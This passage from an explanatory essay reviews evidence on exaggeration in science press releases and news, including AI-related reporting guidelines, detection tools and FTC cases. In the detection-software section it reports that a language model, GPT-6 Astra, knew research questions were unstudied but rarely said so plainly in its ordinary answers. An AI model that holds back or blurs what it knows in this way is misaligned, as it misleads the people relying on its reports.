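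Press officers could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Two people who did not know which group a release belonged to then coded the 2,257 news stories about the releases.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomised, whether or not the press office took the advice, while an as-treated analysis compares releases by their published wording. Each cell in the table shows the figure with the suggestion or feature first, then the figure without it.

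| In the news | Intention-to-treat | As-treated |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56%, 52% | 60%, 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62%, 60% | 67%, 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show a cause | 15%, 10% | 20%, under 1% |

Of the three intention-to-treat differences, only the one for headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the group that got both suggestions. In that group, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that got only the wording advice. The paper's interval for the odds ratio, 1.2 to 1.9, also seems to describe the group that got both suggestions, because it centres on about 1.5. Comparing 62% with 52% gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, while comparing 56% with 52% gives only 1.2.

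The trial had little chance of finding a larger effect, because the groups ended up with similar releases. Of the 144 releases due for wording advice, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the advice for another 24, so it changed only 35. Among issued releases, 76% of headlines matched the evidence in the groups due for wording advice, compared with 70% in the other groups. If a well-worded release raises the chance of a well-worded news headline by 28 points, as the as-treated figures suggest, this six-point difference would produce a difference of less than two points in the news. For caveats, the same calculation predicts a difference of about 4.6 points, and the trial found five.

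Adams and colleagues therefore relied mostly on the as-treated analysis, which loses the protection of randomisation, so scientists with careful releases may also have been more careful in interviews. This objection is weaker for caveats, because reporters almost never mentioned the limits of a correlation unless the release did. Medical Xpress (2019) gives an example from MailOnline, whose story on smoking and liver health repeated a researcher's warning that the study could not show whether giving up smoking led people to drink less or the reverse. Even so, four out of five stories left such a statement out.

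Careful wording did not noticeably reduce coverage. When releases were compared by randomly assigned group, 55% made the news both with and without the wording advice. In the caveat group, 53% made the news, compared with 56% in the group without caveats, so caveats may have reduced coverage slightly. When releases were instead compared by what they contained, those with a caveat got more coverage than those without (66% against 52%), but, as in the earlier Cardiff studies, the caveats may not have caused the difference.

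Press officers also added caveats more often without being told to. In the two years before the trial, fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about cause, compared with over 30% of the drafts sent to the trial. Either the officers were more careful because they knew researchers would read their drafts, or the offices that volunteered were already improving.

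The trial did not test AI research specifically, and it excluded simulations, so a press release about computer-predicted molecules would not have qualified. It also focused on the distinction between cause and correlation, which is not the one that AI releases most often blur. Adams and colleagues expect news stories to preserve careful wording about other kinds of evidence too, but acknowledge that this still needs confirmation.

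### Caveats and readers' interest

Press officers may leave out caveats because they fear boring people. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) used four sets of experiments to test whether caveats make stories less interesting. In the first set, people read nine short news stories online, some ending with a caveat. They rated, from 0 to 100, either how confident the researchers were or how interesting the story was.

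A general caveat, saying that the scientists wanted more research, lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points. A specific caveat, which also explained why they wanted it, lowered perceived confidence by 19. Interest changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, a more appealing topic raised interest by 10 points, so the method could detect changes in interest.

Bott and colleagues found that even meaningless caveats lowered perceived confidence by six points. To a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, they added the "caveat" that testosterone also increased activity in a part of the brain whose function scientists debate, which places no limit on the finding. The same material did not lower confidence when it began with a phrase such as "in an exciting development", so readers were evidently responding in part to the word "caveat". A press officer who can't simplify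 a limitation should therefore probably include it anyway, but a release can also sound modest without telling readers anything useful.

Caveats did not seem to affect the trainee journalists' choices. The trainees gave 323 reasons for their decisions about releases with caveats, and only 17 concerned the caveat or the need for more research. All 17 were reasons for rejecting the release, so a caveat may occasionally stop a journalist from covering a story.

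These experiments are good evidence that people who read a caveat understand it as caution. They are weaker evidence about how people ordinarily read, because participants were paid to click through to the caveat at the end, and the researchers discarded answers from people who failed a memory test. None of the experiments concerned AI.

### Naming the mouse

In 2019 the scientist James Heathers started a Twitter account, @justsaysinmice, to add the missing words "in mice" to headlines about animal studies. *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* (Triunfol and Gouveia, 2021) examined whether scientists could prevent the omission by naming the animal in their own titles. Of 623 papers on Alzheimer's research in mice, 405 mentioned mice in the title.

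When the title of a mouse study mentioned mice, 46% of news headlines about it did too, compared with 10% when the title didn't. Most of that gap came from one specialist website, Alzforum, which lists new papers under their original titles. Without the copied titles, the figures were 20% and 14%, a much smaller but still statistically significant difference.

Papers on mouse studies that did not mention mice in the title also got more attention, averaging 3.9 news stories instead of 3.0 and almost twice as many tweets. The comparison is observational, and papers with broader findings may have had both shorter titles and wider appeal. Still, it suggests that candour may sometimes reduce the attention a paper gets.

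Requiring authors to name the species in the title may not be enough. Only eight of the 156 journals did so, and about a third of the papers that those eight published in the sample did not comply. The British universities' agreement to be open about animal research seems to have worked better, as fewer press releases afterwards left out that the research was on animals. AI researchers could similarly put "in stored scans" or "in simulation" in their titles, but nobody has measured how this would affect news coverage.

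### Reporting guidelines for AI studies

Two guidelines were written specifically for medical AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, including the version of the AI system, how people used its output, and its errors. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for prediction models. Researchers should state in the title whether they developed or evaluated a model and for which patients, and report calibration as well as how well the model ranks people. TRIPOD+AI also has a separate checklist for abstracts, where much of the spin appears.

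In 2024 Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomised trials of AI against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial met 90% of the items, but researchers reported using the guideline in only 10 trials, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Many of the trials might have been reported just as completely without it. Researchers often failed to give the software version or to say whether others could access the software.

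These guidelines are the remedy that best fits AI research, but they govern what a paper must include, not how strongly it may word a conclusion. A paper can meet every requirement and still describe a result as "clearly superior". The guidelines also don't cover press releases. In the *BMJ* column "Research press releases need better policing", McCartney (2014) proposed a similar guideline for releases, drafted with Carmel Turner. They asked when a release is appropriate at all, and whether it should have to declare conflicts of interest and the study's limitations.

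### Labels that state the type of evidence

In June 2018 Britain's Science Media Centre, an independent press office for science, launched a voluntary labelling scheme that the Academy of Medical Sciences had recommended. Up to three labels at the top of a press release show whether the study was peer-reviewed, what type of study it was, and whether it was done in people, animals, human embryos or cells. The labels describe the evidence without judging whether the science is good; a backer told Times Higher Education that they are "not a kite mark" (*Labelling system for press releases aims to reduce exaggeration*).

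According to Scimex's *introducing three new labels*, PLOS, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* adopted the labelling scheme, and Scimex adapted it for Australia. The main evidence of its effect is a survey of 29 press officers. Lethbridge summarised the survey in *the labelling system for medical research press releases*, when about 40 institutions were using the labels. Most respondents said the labels made little or no difference. About a quarter said they had changed a headline or might have done, and 17% said the same of their wording. Two of the 29 had decided at least once not to issue a release. The respondents had chosen both to join the scheme and to answer the survey, their answers relied on memory, and nobody compared their releases with anyone else's.

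BMJ calls the results of its labelling work with Cardiff University "positive" but gives no figures. The trial by Adams and colleagues tested wording and caveats, not labels.

The labels in the Science Media Centre's *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research* (2024) fit AI research poorly. There is no category for AI, and the nearest is "simulation / modelling". A test of a model on old scans could be labelled an observational study in people, and so could a test on new patients as they arrive, so the label would not show the difference that matters most. A mouse experiment with random assignment counts as a "Randomised Controlled Trial", which a hurried reporter may mistake for a trial in patients unless the word "Animals" is next to it. "Not peer-reviewed" would be a useful label for many AI companies' announcements, but the scheme covers only medical research and companies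 don't have to use it.

### Comments from outside experts

Science media centres also collect comments from independent scientists and send them to reporters, often before an embargo ends. BMJ sends all its releases to the British centre for this purpose. The service gives reporters on deadline something to quote besides the release. Stories with independent quotes contain less hype, though this is only a correlation.

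Outside comment can add mistakes as well as remove them. When the first Cardiff study appeared, the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings* (2014) collected thoughtful reactions, including one noting that the study was only correlational. But its introduction said that university releases were exaggerated "compared with media releases authored by peer reviewed journals". The Cardiff team had in fact compared the university releases with the journal articles.

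Caveats may also work better when they come from the study's own scientists. SciComm Bites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment by Ratcliffe and Wicke in which readers found a news story more credible when the scientists behind the research admitted its limits, but not when outsiders pointed them out. An outside critic, however, may want readers to find the story less credible.

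Nobody has run a trial of expert comment on AI news, but two of OpenAI's mathematical claims offer a suggestive comparison. One was its false Erdős claim, and the other was its unit distance proof, which outside mathematicians checked before the company announced it.

### Treating the release as part of the publication

In *Preventing bad reporting on health research* (2014), the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre proposed making scientists answerable for their publicity, because people routinely ignored the existing guidelines for press officers and academics. Under his proposal, every academic press release would name the press officers and at least one of the paper's authors as responsible for it. The paper would link to the release so that colleagues could see it, and journals would publish letters correcting the release, as they do for the paper.

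Goldacre also suggested, "mischievously", that someone use the Cardiff team's public data to name the worst offenders, and that a funder pay for an ongoing public ranking to see whether it changed behaviour. A reader soon replied with a basic analysis of the data, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of such a ranking.

Exaggerated causal claims in press releases fell after the first Cardiff paper, which is the closest thing to a test, but the fall could be chance. Bratton and colleagues also calculated that even a real fall of that size would do little for readers. If 70% of news stories exaggerate when the release does and 15% when it doesn't, halving the share of exaggerated releases would cut the share of exaggerated stories only from about 30% to 22%.

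Naming authors may do more to correct false claims than to prevent them. Using their own names didn't stop OpenAI's staff from making the false Erdős claim, but it showed critics whom to address. Goldacre's second idea, linking the release to the paper, can't work when a company publishes an announcement without a paper.

### Software that compares the paper with the release

A program can look for exaggeration by finding the main claim in the paper and the matching claim in the press release, then scoring the strength of each. A common scale gives 0 for "no relationship", 1 for a correlation, 2 for a hedged cause ("may raise") and 3 for a plain cause ("raises"). If the paper scores 1 and the release scores 3, the release exaggerates the finding. If the scores are reversed, the release understates the finding.

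Yu and colleagues used this approach to estimate how often press releases present a correlation as a cause. Wright and Augenstein (2021) point out in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* that Yu and colleagues trained their models on papers and releases that were not paired with each other, and did not check the final comparison against pairs labelled by experts. Wright and Augenstein built a test set of such labelled pairs from the Cardiff data. Of its 663 pairs, the release exaggerates the paper's findings in 144, understates them in 113 and matches them in 406.

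Researchers tried two methods of detecting exaggeration in press releases. One model took the paper's claim and the release's claim together and predicted directly whether the release exaggerated. Another scored each claim separately and compared the scores. Averaged over the three categories, the first method had an F1 score of 47 out of 100, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The second method reached 61, though it had far more training data. A program that always output "match" would be right 61% of the time but would have an F1 of only about 25, because it would find no exaggeration.

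With an F1 of 61, the models are too inaccurate to be used to accuse anyone of overstatement. They had the most trouble distinguishing "causes" from "may cause", the distinction a press officer most needs. People had also made the task easier by picking out the right sentence from each document beforehand. Wright and Augenstein advised caution in using the models.

The best newer language models do much better on related tasks, such as recognising spin in cancer abstracts, though the results aren't directly comparable. Zyskind found that GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of a set of research questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. That share rose to 95% when Zyskind had the model make its judgement and check each cited paper separately, then used a fixed rule to assemble the answer from the results. A press office using a chatbot should probably,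 in a similar way, ask it to compare one claim at a time with the paper instead of asking it to write a careful release.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for detecting overstatement in AI research papers. The researchers collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and trained a model to score each one from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), using the evidence in the rest of the paper. Eight language models supplied the training scores, with the help of peer reviewers' comments. When two specialists rated 30 claims each, the agreement between human and automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good enough to help authors find sentences to recheck. The tool checks papers rather than press releases, but papers may be the better place to start for AI, since so much of the overstatement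 is already there.

Researchers have measured how well these programs detect exaggeration, but not what writers do when the programs warn them, so no one has yet shown that any of the programs reduces exaggeration.

### Regulators and false claims about AI

American regulators can punish some overstatement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced five AI cases in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, because the company had developed its model on academic writing. Claiming that a medical tool works in the clinic because it worked on stored scans is the same error.

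The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in March 2024 for false statements about their use of AI. Texas reached a settlement the same year with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the software produced false information.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against the AI writing tool Rytr, saying the order burdened innovation. It had brought that case because customers might use the tool to write fake reviews, not because of false claims about the technology. The FTC's rule against unsupported claims was therefore still in place at the start of 2026, but the agency was less willing to hold a company responsible for how others might misuse its product.

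All these cases involve companies selling things to customers or investors. A university that announces a cure in mice isn't selling anything to either group, and a company's post about a discovery is hard to classify even if it also advertises a model. The Food and Drug Administration forbids developers to promote an experimental drug as safe or effective, but it lets them report scientific findings, including in the general press. A regulator with more power over science news would also have to decide which scientific claims are exaggerated, and scholars disagree about that.

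### An invented press release, rewritten

Suppose a model trained on 3,000 molecules ranks 50,000 others in two hours. Researchers spend eight months testing the top 200 in dishes, and 12 stop a drug-resistant hospital bacterium from growing. They give the best one to 10 mice with infected wounds and leave 10 untreated, without assigning the mice to the two groups at random. A day later, the treated mice have 1% as many bacteria as the untreated mice. A journal publishes the study after peer review. The lead researcher, Dr Cole, owns shares in a company that has licensed the compound.

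The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the new release.

| First draft | What is wrong | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| (No label) | Reporters can't see the stage at a glance | Peer-reviewed. Experimental study. Animals, cells |
| "AI discovers antibiotic that defeats deadly superbug" | Readers will think of a medicine for people, and of a machine working alone | "Compound picked out by AI fights drug-resistant infection in mice" |
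| "The AI did in two hours what takes scientists years." | Compares a computer search with a whole research project | "A computer model ranked 50,000 compounds in two hours. Researchers then spent eight months testing the best 200." |
| "It is 94% accurate." | True of stored test data, in which nearly every molecule was useless and easy to rule out | "Twelve of the 200 stopped the bacteria growing in a dish." |
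| "The drug wipes out the infection." | Drops the mice, and 1% of the bacteria survived | "In a test on 20 mice with infected wounds, those given the best compound had about 1% as many bacteria after a day as untreated mice." |
| "Patients could benefit within two years." | No one has finished the animal safety tests, and human trials alone usually take longer | "Nobody has tested the compound in people. It must first pass further safety tests in animals." |
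| "This changes everything," said Dr Cole. | Makes a forecast that the press officer could not have made | "I made the lab repeat it, because I didn't believe the first plates," said Dr Cole. "But plenty of compounds cure mice and then fail in people." |
| (Nothing on limits) | Leaves reporters to work them out | "What this study does not show: whether the compound is safe for people, or works better than existing antibiotics." |
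| (Nothing on money) | Hides a reason to be enthusiastic | "Dr Cole owns shares in a company that has licensed the compound." |

The section on what the study does not show follows a tip the Cardiff researchers gave scientists in an interview with the British Neuroscience Association. Dr Cole states the main caveat in a direct quote because readers seem to respond better to that and reporters like quotes.

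The new version is longer, but it keeps most of what makes the story appealing, including the AI, the resistant bacteria and a scientist who didn't believe the result. Putting the mice in the headline might reduce coverage. If Dr Cole's team later finds that the compound is toxic, the university won't have to take anything back.
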